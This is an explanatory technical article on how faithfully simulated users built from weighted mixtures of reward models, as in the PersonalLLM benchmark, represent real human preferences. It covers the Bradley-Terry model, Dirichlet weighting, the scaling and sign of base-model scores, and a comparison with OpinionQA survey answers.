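# How faithfully reward-model users stand in for real human preferences

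## What is a simulated reward-model user, and what would make one faithful?

A reward-model user is a simulated person whose preferences come from one or more reward models, the scoring programs that developers train on comparisons between chatbot answers. Researchers create these users to study personalisation, which means adapting a language model to its individual user. That work depends on knowing what many different people would choose, and asking them takes time and money. Most of the evidence on how well simulated people match real ones concerns a different kind of simulator, a language model instructed to play a person, so the two should not be confused.

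*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that proposed making users from weighted mixtures of reward models, uses the question "What to try in Italy?" to illustrate prompts with several good answers. One response suggests pizza in Naples, and another suggests the history at the Colosseum. A real traveller would choose between them herself. In a simulation, a reward model takes in the question with each answer and scores it, and the experimenter records the higher-scoring answer as the user's choice. If Naples scored 2.1 and the Colosseum 1.3, for example, the experimenter would record Naples.

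### From choices to scores

The record of the traveller's choice is a preference pair: one prompt, two responses and a label for the one she preferred. Reward models learn from many thousands of these. In the usual design, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts two scores into the probability of a choice:

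$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y and y' are the responses, r is the score, and the curved sign means "preferred to". The traveller's two scores differ by 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the formula predicts that Naples wins about 69 comparisons in 100. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102.1 and 101.3 would give the same 69%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, where the penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. For this pair, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose Naples and 1.17 if the rater chose the Colosseum.

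Many simulations ignore the probability and always choose the higher-scoring response. A simulated traveller of this kind picks Naples every time. In an early example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model because human labels were expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs this way, and smaller reward models were trained on the labels. Drawing the labels at random had given noisier results. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that synthetic users are perfectly consistent by construction, unlike real people.

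### Why researchers simulate the people

A global reward model, trained on everyone's pooled labels, cannot serve both the traveller and a neighbour who would rather see the Colosseum. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two answers split an audience 51 to 49. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while mixing the answers in proportion disappoints everyone about half the time. A personalised reward model avoids this dilemma by accounting for who is judging, so it needs comparisons from many people, each tagged with the person who made it.

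The same paper contains a result on how many people. Suppose m raters each label n pairs. For any one preference predictor, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between its average error on those labels and its average error across the whole population is at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{1}{n}V_{\text{within}} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln(2/\delta)$$

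V-within measures how much the error varies from pair to pair for the same person, and V-between measures how much the average error varies from person to person. More labels per rater reduce only the effect of V-within. For example, if both variances are 0.05 (an illustrative value), 20 raters with 25 labels each give a bound of 0.21 at 95% confidence. Unlimited labels from the same 20 people would still give 0.21. Collecting the original 500 labels from 500 people instead would lower the bound to 0.04.

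Long histories also matter because an experimenter has to give a method some of a person's choices to learn from and keep others for the test. With 25 test choices, the measured accuracy for that person has a standard error of up to ten percentage points.

Almost no human dataset has both many people and a long history for each person. Dong and colleagues found that opinion surveys offer only multiple-choice answers, and that most collections of judgements on free text stay within narrow domains. PRISM, the main exception, has too little data from each participant. It contains 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people, a little over five each (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026). *One Adapts to Any* (2026) imitates scarce feedback by shortening the histories of people who rated summaries of Reddit posts, but leaves PRISM's histories unchanged because they are already so short. Even *PerSPL*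 (October 2026) has only 40 real people in its Reddit test and 38 in its test on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots.

Experimenters can create as many simulated users as they like. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) trains on 100 of them and tests on 120, and Zollo and colleagues built a history of 10,000 users with 50 prompts each. Matching that history would take half a million human comparisons. The labelling effort behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, took roughly nine months at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, for 10 to 70 US cents a pair. At those rates, half a million pairs would cost between 50,000 and 350,000 dollars and take more than three years. Skywork also employed fewer than twenty annotators, so a reward model trained on a very large dataset can reflect the preferences of very few people. Commercial prices are higher. Lambert puts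 a smaller contract for human preference data at about half a million dollars.

Participants' wages are sometimes affordable, though. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants at £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, which works out at about £5,500 for more than 67,000 preference judgements. But each change to a personalisation method produces new responses that nobody has judged, and no research group can recall 530 people after every code change. A reward-model user can score the new responses immediately. Privacy is another difficulty. Balog and Zhai (2025) note in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* that records of real interactions tend to contain sensitive information and that companies restrict access to them.

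### Two kinds of simulator

A persona-prompted simulator works from a written description of a user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) has a language model play 84 users, each with two traits, such as a preference for concise answers. Kirk and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each participant's demographics and their own statements about values and how AI should behave. The simulator can also be a reward model, as when Zollo and colleagues gave 500 written personas to a single reward model as a comparison for their own method. These simulated users are still persona-prompted, because only the text distinguishes one from another.

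A reward-model user consists of the base reward models and a weight for each, with no description of the user. Suppose one base model scores Naples 2.1 and the Colosseum 1.3, while a second scores them 0.4 and 1.8. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives Naples 1.76 and the Colosseum 1.40, and so chooses Naples. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the scores are 0.91 and 1.65, and the user chooses the Colosseum. Balog and Zhai regard even a single reward model as "essentially a user simulator", which is true in the narrow sense that it predicts a choice.

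The two kinds have different weaknesses. Prompted language models are prone to stereotyping. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which language models given an identity to play answered more like outsiders expect a group to answer than like its members do. Reward-model users avoid this because they have no identity. But when a researcher draws their weights at random, there is no real traveller whose choices could confirm or refute the simulated ones, so testing such a user against a person first requires fitting the weights to that person's choices. Reward-model users also can only judge, whereas a prompted language model can hold a conversation.

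### Four meanings of fidelity

People who call a simulator faithful can mean at least four things. The loosest is aggregate fidelity, which means that the simulator matches real people on averages, such as the share of travellers who pick Naples or which of several chatbots wins most often.

Two groups can have the same average preferences but differ in how much their members disagree. For example, ten people might each judge ten pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair about food and the other about history. Food wins 60% of the time if six people always choose it and four always choose history, but also if all ten people choose it in six of their pairs. A personalisation method could learn a great deal from the first group and almost nothing from the second. Prompted language models tend to give less varied answers than people do. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a set of "digital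 twins", language models each given a real person's earlier answers. Their accuracy reached 87.7% of the human ceiling, but their answers varied markedly less than people's.

Individual fidelity is agreement with a particular person, choice by choice. A simulator can match the averages perfectly and have very little of it, as five invented travellers show:

| | Ada | Ben | Carla | Dev | Elif | Share choosing Naples |
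|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real choice | Naples | Naples | Naples | Colosseum | Colosseum | 60% |
| Simulated choice | Naples | Colosseum | Colosseum | Naples | Naples | 60% |

The shares agree exactly, but the simulator is right only about Ada. Kirk and colleagues found a similar but less extreme result when they compared their prompted GPT-4o users with the people they represented. The strengths of four chatbots estimated from the simulated rankings correlated at 0.98 or better with the human estimates. Yet the simulated user named the person's favourite chatbot in only 32% to 40% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. The fair upper reference is below 100% because people do not fully agree with themselves. The favourite implied by participants' own ratings matched the chatbot they ranked first 68.8% of the time, a figure called the self-consistency ceiling.

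In the remaining sense, simulated users are faithful if an experiment on them leads to the same conclusion as one on people. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, made this their criterion of success. They used prompted language models without personas, and the ranking of training methods in simulation correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from human data. Agreement on individual labels was not enough. Their first simulator, GPT-4 with one prompt, matched human raters 65% of the time, about as often as the raters matched one another (66%), but it gave qualitatively different results on over-optimisation, the point at which further training against a reward model makes answers worse. They had to imitate the raters' variability by using thirteen different simulated annotators and randomly flipping a quarter of the labels. Simulated users can also make results look too good. *Mind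 the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language-model simulators with 451 people and finds the simulators so cooperative that AI agents succeed more often with them than with humans.

All four meanings take human answers as the standard, but those answers can be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often respond without holding a real opinion. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A simulator that perfectly reproduced the original labels would also have reproduced the verdicts that depended on those raters.

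### Test environment or replacement

How much fidelity a simulator needs depends on its job. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether learning each traveller's taste works better than giving everyone the majority answer. Among the five simulated travellers, learning individual tastes satisfies all five, and the majority answer satisfies three. The result is the same when the methods learn from the real travellers' choices and are tested on those travellers. The simulation therefore ranked the two methods correctly, even though it was wrong about four of the five people. But if the researcher trains a personalised chatbot on the simulated labels and gives it to the real travellers, only Ada gets the answer she wanted, whereas giving everyone the majority answer would have satisfied three.

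In the first case the simulated users serve as a test environment, and in the second they replace human labels. Zollo and colleagues claim only the first use. They say they do not claim to depict human behaviour with high fidelity, and they compare their benchmark to ImageNet, an image collection that includes unrealistic tasks such as telling 120 dog breeds apart, but on which progress carried over to practical vision systems. Dubois and colleagues likewise say they aim to analyse methods, not to train a good model on simulated data. Balog and Zhai offer a precedent from search engines, where gaps in the human relevance judgements seem to have little effect on how systems perform relative to each other.

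These arguments are reasonable, but they assume that simulated tastes are about as easy to learn as real ones. If the five travellers follow their own taste only 70% of the time, perfect personalisation satisfies them in 70% of cases, and giving everyone the majority answer satisfies them in 54%. Personalisation's advantage falls from 40 points to 16, even before the method has to learn from noisy histories. If the gaps between methods are narrow, their ranking could easily change.

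Replacing people with simulated users requires much more. Developers already use synthetic preference data widely, and Lambert reports that academic studies find it comparable to human data, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Hullman and colleagues, writing about language models as stand-ins for participants in behavioural research, accept simulation for exploratory work such as choosing which study to run next. They don't think a good match with human results in an earlier study is enough to support conclusions about people, because even small errors can be correlated with what is being studied. In one demonstration they cite, labels with 90% accuracy biased an estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

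The same arithmetic applies to labels from any source, including weighted reward models. In a hypothetical sample of 100 younger and 100 older people, half of each group prefers short answers. A simulator mislabels ten of the younger people as preferring short answers and ten of the older people as preferring long ones. It labels 90% of individuals correctly and gets the overall average right, but its labels show 60% of the young and 40% of the old preferring short answers, a 20-point age gap that doesn't exist. To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that the simulator's errors are unrelated to anything the study measures, and Hullman and colleagues observe that anyone who could be confident of that would no longer need the simulation.

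## How is a population of users built from reward models?

PersonalLLM, the benchmark by Zollo and colleagues, consists of prompts, responses and scores. An experimenter creates each user by choosing ten weights. Design decisions, some easy to overlook, determine what the users can prefer and how hard their preferences are to learn.

### Prompts, responses and scores

Zollo and colleagues began with 37,919 prompts from public collections. They dropped those longer than 2,400 characters, because most reward models accept only 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and randomly selected 10,402 of the rest. About 78% come from conversations that Anthropic gathered to train a helpful assistant, and 12% from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset. The other 995 come from RewardBench, a benchmark for evaluating reward models.

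Eight language models, all strong in 2024, then answered every prompt: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Cohere's Command R+, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. In ordinary preference data, one response is often plainly worse, so nearly everyone rejects it. Zollo and colleagues wanted responses of similar quality and length that differed in subtler ways, such as political viewpoint or culture, so that the choice would be a matter of taste.

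Some prompts leave little room for preference. The one complete example in the documentation asks for five words that rhyme with "cat". All eight responses list hat, mat and three similar words, and they differ mainly in formatting and whether they have an introductory sentence. A person might not care which response she got, but a simulated user nearly always has a favourite because exact ties between scores are very rare.

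Ten existing reward models scored all 83,216 responses, which produced 832,160 scores. Some reward models return slightly different scores when a computer processes several texts at once, so Zollo and colleagues had the models process one response at a time. They reserved 1,000 prompts for testing and left 9,402 for training. A user's score for a response is then a weighted sum:

$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{i,b}\, RM_b(x,y)$$

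Here RM_b(x,y) is the score that base model b gives to response y for prompt x, and w_{i,b} is user i's weight on that model. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Once the scores are stored, adding a user takes only ten random numbers. To build a user's history, Zollo and colleagues pair the responses with the highest and lowest weighted scores and label the higher-scoring one as preferred. Experimenters can use the same formula to score what a personalised chatbot writes later, but they must first run all ten base models on the new text.

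The method relies on the hypothesis that reward models largely agree about the pairs developers usually train them on, where one response is clearly better, but disagree about which of eight good responses is best. If this is true, ten models are enough to build a varied population.

### How one number shapes the population

Zollo and colleagues draw each user's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions that add up to 1. Its only setting here is the concentration parameter α. One way to make a draw is to generate ten random positive numbers from a gamma distribution with shape α and divide each by their total. If α is large, the ten numbers are similar, so every user weights every model at about a tenth and all the users agree. If α is small, one number is usually much larger than the rest, so the user is nearly a copy of a single base model.

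The sum of a user's squared weights measures how concentrated they are. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The reciprocal, about 1.5, can be read as the effective number of models behind that user. It would be 1 for a user with all the weight on one model and 10 for a user with ten equal weights. For the Dirichlet distribution over ten models, the expected values are

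$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_b^2\big] = \frac{\alpha(\alpha+1)}{10\alpha(10\alpha+1)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^2\Big] = \frac{\alpha+1}{10\alpha+1}$$

Zollo and colleagues examined populations with α set to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used 0.05 for their personalisation experiments. At 0.05, the expected sum is 1.05/1.5 = 0.70, which corresponds to about 1.4 effective models per user. The last column of this table gives the probability that a single model has more than half of a user's weight.

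| α | Expected sum of squared weights | Effective models per user | Users with over half their weight on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 1.0 | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 99.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 5.5 | 2% |

At α = 0.05, a population of 1,000 consists of ten clusters of roughly 91 users, each centred on one base model, and about 86 users with no dominant model. About 38% of users have more than 90% of their weight on one model. The population is therefore more like ten types of user than a thousand distinct individuals. The 10,000 users in the benchmark's interaction history add many more labelled prompts but few new preferences.

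This could make personalisation look easier than it is. A method that has learned the ten archetypes only has to identify which one a new user resembles. Because the users' choices contain no noise, a comparison that splits the base models evenly would eliminate half of the candidates, and four such comparisons could be enough to tell ten archetypes apart.

Raising α doesn't solve the problem, because it makes users more alike. At α = 1, a typical user mixes five or six of the ten base models, and all the mixtures move towards the average of the ten. Zollo and colleagues observed that users clustered very tightly around the base models at α = 0.01 and that preferences became more uniform as α rose. With only ten base models, an experimenter has to accept smaller differences between users to make each user more complex.

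### When one model's scores drown out another's

The weights have their intended meaning only if the base models' scores have a similar spread. Suppose a user has a weight of 0.2 on model A and 0.8 on model B. A's scores typically vary by 2.5 points around an average of 5.5, and B's by 0.4 around an average of 0.5. After weighting, A's scores still vary more than B's (0.5 points compared with 0.32), so A affects the user's preferences more despite its smaller weight. Standardising corrects this by subtracting each model's average from its scores and dividing by their standard deviation, which is the typical variation around that average.

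| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw | 8 | 3 | Response 1 |
| Model B, raw | 0.1 | 0.9 | Response 2 |
| User, raw | 1.68 | 1.32 | Response 1 |
| Model A, standardised | 1 | −1 | Response 1 |
| Model B, standardised | −1 | 1 | Response 2 |
| User, standardised | −0.6 | 0.6 | Response 2 |

With raw scores, model A determines the choice even though its weight is only 0.2. Its gap of 5 points contributes 1.0 to the difference, while B's gap of 0.8 points contributes 0.64 in the other direction. The user would choose Response 2 only if B's weight exceeded 0.86. With standardised scores, model B determines the choice, as expected from its weight of 0.8.

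Only the spread of a model's scores causes this trouble. Adding 100 to all of A's scores would raise both responses' totals by 20 and leave the choice unchanged. Real reward models can differ greatly in both the level and the spread of their scores. The documentation of PaddleNLP, a software library for language models, shows the output of the Beaver reward model, a close relative of one of PersonalLLM's ten, for a short exchange of greetings. The values at successive points in the text lie between about −18 and −24. The low level would not affect which response a weighted sum favors, but variation of several points could outweigh a model whose scores differ by tenths.

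Raw scores preserve how strongly each model favors a response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's gap of 5 means that Response 1 would win 99% of comparisons, while B's gap of 0.8 means that Response 2 would win 69%. Perhaps a near-certain prediction should count for more than a less certain one. But the spread of a model's scores also depends on how its developers trained it, which has nothing to do with any user's taste. In the archetype calculation above, if one model's raw scores have a much wider spread than the rest, some users assigned to other clusters will choose the responses that model scores highest, and the population will have fewer distinct tastes than its weights imply.

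Zollo and colleagues apply the weights directly to the base models' scores and describe no standardisation. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) compute their users' scores the same way in *PAFO*, a study of whether personalised reward models serve people with unusual tastes. Barreto and colleagues took more care in one experiment, where each user's score was a sum of thirteen measurements of the text, such as its length or proportion of adverbs. They rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1 and centred it on its median before adding them up. PersonalLLM's dataset includes each base model's scores, so anyone using it can compare how widely the ten models' scores vary and standardise them before sampling users.

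### The ten base models

Zollo and colleagues chose ten openly available models that had done well on RewardBench:

| Base reward model | Publisher | Underlying language model |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Gemma-2B | weqweasdas | Gemma 2B |
| RM-Gemma-7B | weqweasdas | Gemma 7B |
| RM-Mistral-7B | weqweasdas | Mistral 7B |
| oasst-rm-2-pythia-6.9b | OpenAssistant | Pythia 6.9B |
| oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | OpenAssistant | Pythia 1.4B |
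| reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2 | OpenAssistant | DeBERTa v3 Large |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0 | hendrydong | Mistral |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | sfairXC | Llama 3 |
| reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct-Unified-Feedback | Ray2333 | Mistral 7B Instruct |
| beaver-7b-v1.0-cost | PKU-Alignment | LLaMA, via Alpaca |

Two publishers account for six of the ten reward models. Each model has the same expected share of the weight, so how common a taste is among the users depends on how many models on the list share it. If the three weqweasdas models score responses in much the same way, about 27% of the users have nearly the same taste at α = 0.05. That percentage does not come from a survey of people. Choosing models by their RewardBench results also limits variety, since high scorers agree with the same reference answers.

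The simulated users' tastes depend on who labelled the reward models' training data. Zollo and colleagues name the models but not their data, and for most of the ten it is hard to infer the data from the name. One name refers to the Unified-Feedback collection. Barreto and colleagues, who used the same ten models, say that all of them were built from human preference data. They add that each model reflects an average over many people, so the models tend to agree considerably. A PersonalLLM user is therefore a mixture of averages, and an average can be much less distinctive than any of the people included in it. Some of the ten models were also probably trained on many of the benchmark's prompts, though not on these eight responses, because Anthropic's conversations are a common source of training data for open reward models.

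The last model on the list is of a different type because it scores responses for harm. PKU-Alignment, a research group at Peking University, uses it alongside a helpfulness model to train its Beaver chatbot. According to *Beaver's Cost Model*, the page that accompanies the harm model, it was trained on a dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF and is meant to help make Beaver safer. It outputs a cost, which is higher for more harmful responses, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

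In PersonalLLM's formula, however, a higher number always means a better response, so the cost model fits only if the experimenter reverses its sign. Zollo and colleagues mention no reversal. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One response gives a brief warning and has a cost of −9, while another explains in detail how the toxic gas forms and has a cost of −4. Both count as safe. A user who relies on this model would choose the warning if the sign were reversed. Otherwise, the user would choose the detailed explanation, or an unsafe response if one were available.

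At α = 0.05, about 91 users in a thousand have most of their weight on the cost model, and on average it has a tenth of each user's weight. The effect is probably milder than a preference for harm suggests, because companies had trained the eight chatbots to avoid dangerous answers. On many prompts, such a user might resemble a person who is tired of warnings and refusals. For the rhymes with "cat", cost can hardly represent any recognisable taste. Some people do dislike excessive caution, but a benchmark should include them on purpose and in a known proportion. Researchers can find out which version they have by checking the stored scores for a few prompts where one response is clearly more dangerous than the others.

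### What the formula assumes about people

Even with the scales and the sign corrected, a weighted sum limits the preferences a user can have. The weights cannot be negative, so when all ten base models score Naples above the Colosseum, every user chooses Naples, whatever the value of α. Barreto and colleagues build less restricted users from thirteen measured properties of the text. Each user either likes or dislikes each property, which allows 2¹³, or 8,192, different users, including an exact opposite for each one. But their preferences cover only those thirteen properties, most of them superficial, while a reward model can respond to qualities that nobody has listed.

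Mixing creates some preferences that none of the base models has. Suppose model A scores three responses 10, 0 and 6, and model B scores them 0, 10 and 6. Neither model ranks the third response first, but a user who weights the models equally scores the responses 5, 5 and 6, and so prefers the third. A user with more than 60% of the weight on either model prefers the response that model scores highest. At α = 0.05, 79% of users have more than 60% of their weight on one model, so compromises of this kind will be uncommon.

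A user's weights also stay the same whatever the topic. The user's preferences can still vary by topic, since a single reward model might favour short answers about arithmetic and long ones about history. But a real person may want a doctor's caution on medical questions and a friend's bluntness on films, and would need different weights for each. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they treat preferences as stable, although real ones can change over time and from task to task. Real users' questions also carry information about who is asking, since a lawyer asks about law more often than other people do. PersonalLLM lacks this information because it assigns prompts to historical users at random.

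Finally, the simulated users' choices contain no noise, and the way the benchmark pairs responses makes it hard to see how much this matters. Suppose a user's scores for the eight responses range from 3.0 down to 0, with the runner-up at 2.8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the user would choose the best response over the worst 95% of the time, so treating that choice as certain changes little. The user would choose the best over the runner-up only 55% of the time. Zollo and colleagues always pair the best response with the worst, so each user's history contains only the clearest choices available. Real people often choose between responses they like about equally, so their histories contain many choices that could easily have gone the other way.

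### Purer and more extreme populations

In one set of experiments, Barreto and colleagues treat each reward model as a single user instead of using mixtures. For PersonalLLM's prompts, they have ten users, who compare the first two of the eight responses. For UltraFeedback, another collection of prompts and responses, they have eight users, five of whom are also among PersonalLLM's ten. In each round, they train a personalised reward model on the choices of all the users but one, give it 50 choices from the remaining user, and test how well it predicts that user's other choices. This design avoids the scale problem because it never adds scores from different models together, and it makes the small number of distinct tastes easy to see.

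Because the reward models agreed so often, Barreto and colleagues discarded every pair on which two or fewer of them disagreed with the majority. With ten users, the most lopsided split left is seven to three, so a global reward model that gives everyone the same answer can be right for at most 70% of them. With eight users, the limit is 62.5%. This is a sensible way to focus on contested cases, but it also guarantees that personalisation has plenty of room to help. Their personalised model matched or beat the global one in most cases. They conjecture that its advantage would be greater with the real people behind the reward models, since averaging has probably removed some of the disagreement. That may be true, although real people's inconsistency would tend to reduce the advantage.

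Zhao and colleagues keep PersonalLLM's weighted sums but set α to 0.001 to create a population with stronger biases. They simulate 100 users, each with 20 preference pairs for training and 20 for testing, and again pair the best of the eight responses with the worst. At this setting, about 96% of users have more than 99% of their weight on one model, so the 100 users are in effect ten reward models, each copied about ten times.

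To find users with unusual tastes, Zhao and colleagues calculate how often the rest of the population would make the same choices as each user. They call the 15% with the least agreement the minority. In a population of near-copies, those fifteen users probably follow just one or two base models. If nobody reversed the sign of the cost model, its followers are obvious candidates, and a method that predicts this minority's choices well may only have learned to predict a preference for riskier answers. The minority's results also come from only 300 test pairs. Zhao and colleagues' method predicts 75.0% of them correctly, against 73.3% for the best alternative, a difference of five pairs.

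In this test, an ordinary global reward model predicted 88% of the majority's choices but only 57% of the minority's. The best personalised method raised the majority's figure to 91%. So although nearly every user was a copy of just one base model, 85 of the 100 agreed so closely about the best and worst responses that a personalised model could improve little on the global one for them.

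## What does the comparison with opinion surveys show?

Zollo and colleagues directly compared PersonalLLM's users with real people in one test. They gave the simulated population multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion polls, and measured how closely its answers matched the public's. The users scored 0.839 out of 1, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. But a program that gave every option an equal share of the answers, whatever the question, would probably score almost as well, so the result is weak evidence that mixtures of reward models resemble the American public.

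### The survey and its score

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It contains 1,498 questions on subjects such as guns, privacy, health and family life, along with the answers of thousands of people. Respondents also gave demographic details, so researchers can work out the answers of each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

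A language model answers a question by assigning a probability to each option. A reward model can score each option as it would a chatbot's response. The share of simulated users who prefer each option then serves as the population's answer.

The representativeness score compares the simulated shares with the human ones. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of moving that would turn one set of shares into the other. Moving a tenth of the answers by two options costs 0.2, for example. For a question with N options in a fixed order, the distance and the score are

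$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \big|F_{\text{sim}}(k) - F_{\text{human}}(k)\big|, \qquad \text{score} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Here F(k) is the share of answers among the first k options. The greatest possible distance is N − 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The overall score is the average over all questions. Santurkar and colleagues leave out refusals to answer, and they place a final option such as "about the same" in the middle of the scale.

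They chose this distance because the order of the options often matters. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that answers "not at all". But only about 40% of the questions resemble rating scales, according to *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) gives the example of who has the most responsibility for reducing made-up news, a question whose options have no natural order. The options begin with the government, technology companies, the public and the news media. If everyone blamed the government, a model that blamed technology companies would score higher than one that blamed the news media, only because Pew listed them in that order.

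### What a program could score without reading the questions

One Pew question is how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. The four options run from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen". Suppose people split 20/30/30/20 (invented figures) and a program gives each option 25%. The first option has 20% of the human answers and 25% of the program's. The first two together have 50% of both, and the first three have 80% and 75%. The differences are 0.05, 0 and 0.05, which add up to a distance of 0.10. Dividing by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.97.

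On a more one-sided question, where people split 60/30/8/2, the differences are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.23, and the same program scores 0.67. Its average over the two questions is 0.82, although it knows nothing about anyone's opinions. A second program that knows the most common answer to every question, and always gives it, does worse:

| Simulated answers | People split 20/30/30/20 | People split 60/30/8/2 | Average |
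|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on each option | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 100% on a most common option | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

So a model can score higher by spreading its answers out, whether or not it has learned anything about the public. This helps to explain the ranking of the language models that Zollo and colleagues compare with their own users. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a capable model for its time, came last, at around 0.70. Santurkar and colleagues found that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. The highest-scoring language model was ada, at between 0.78 and 0.84 depending on the group. It was one of the smallest models in the study, and OpenAI had not trained it on human feedback.

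PersonalLLM's reward-model users matched the opinions of nearly every group better than the listed language models did, but often only slightly. The model ada did slightly better for people who had not finished high school (0.835 against 0.832) and tied with the users for very conservative people (0.811). The users' lead over ada was 0.007 for Republicans and 0.038 for atheists.

Zollo and colleagues report no score for equal shares. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, calculated one for 22 of the groups, using 500 of the OpinionQA questions that divide those groups most. The average distance was 0.178, which corresponds to a score of 0.822. (Their printed formula omits the division by N − 1, but the figures almost certainly include it. Without it, a distance of 0.178 would mean that people's answers to a typical question were almost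 evenly spread.)

For the same 22 groups, the published scores of PersonalLLM's users average 0.830, and ada's average 0.813. The users score about 0.008 higher than equal shares. That difference is too small to mean much, because the users and equal shares were scored on different sets of questions, and equal shares might score higher or lower on the full set. The human answers are public, so anyone could calculate the equal-shares score on the full set without running a model.

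### Why some groups seem better represented

If a simulated population mostly spreads its answers evenly across the options, it should appear to represent the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found this pattern in language models. They first gave 43 models questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey. Many models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". When the researchers shuffled the options and averaged the results, the models without further training gave nearly equal shares to every option, whatever the question.

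They then repeated the test with the Pew polls. Every model they tested was closer to an equal split among the answer options than to any of the 60 groups, and its score for a group depended largely on how evenly that group's answers were split. For example, the poorest people had the most even split among income groups, and moderates had the most even split among political groups. People over 65 and widowed people had the least even splits in their categories.

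PersonalLLM's scores mostly follow the same pattern. Its users match the poorest income group and political moderates best (both 0.838). They match people over 65 worst of any age group (0.818) and widowed people worst of any marital status (0.819). Religion fits the pattern less well, because Protestants and Catholics had the most even answers of the religious groups, but the users match people with no particular religion best. The pattern also has a less damaging explanation, since users who really resembled the average American would probably match moderates well too.

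Single reward models show a similar pattern. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven of them, including two of PersonalLLM's ten base models, on OpinionQA. Scores depended more on the reward model than on the group. Groups also ranked in a broadly similar order across the seven models, with people from the American South and people with less formal education matched best. Elle interprets this shared ranking as a social bias in reward models. It could also reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread, because low-income respondents were again among the best matched and people with extreme political views among the worst.

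The way Elle turned scores into shares could explain why the choice of model mattered so much. The method, called softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If a reward model gives four options scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, their shares are 32%, 26%, 22% and 20%. If another model's scores are ten times as large, the first option's share is 86%. The first model would usually get a higher representativeness score, even though both rank the options identically.

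### How newer language models do

The language models that PersonalLLM's users outscored date from 2023 or earlier. Researchers have since obtained better results on the same polls. The first three rows of this table use no information about which group is answering. For the Llama 3 results, Suh and colleagues told the 2024 model which group to represent.

| Source of the answers | Questions | Average score for 22 groups |
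|---|---|---|
| ada | Full set | 0.813 |
| Equal shares | 500 | 0.822 |
| PersonalLLM's users | Full set | 0.830 |
| Llama 3 70B, told the group | 500 | 0.862 |
| Llama 3 70B, also trained on other polls | 500 | 0.906 |
| Random resample of the real respondents | 500 | 0.969 |

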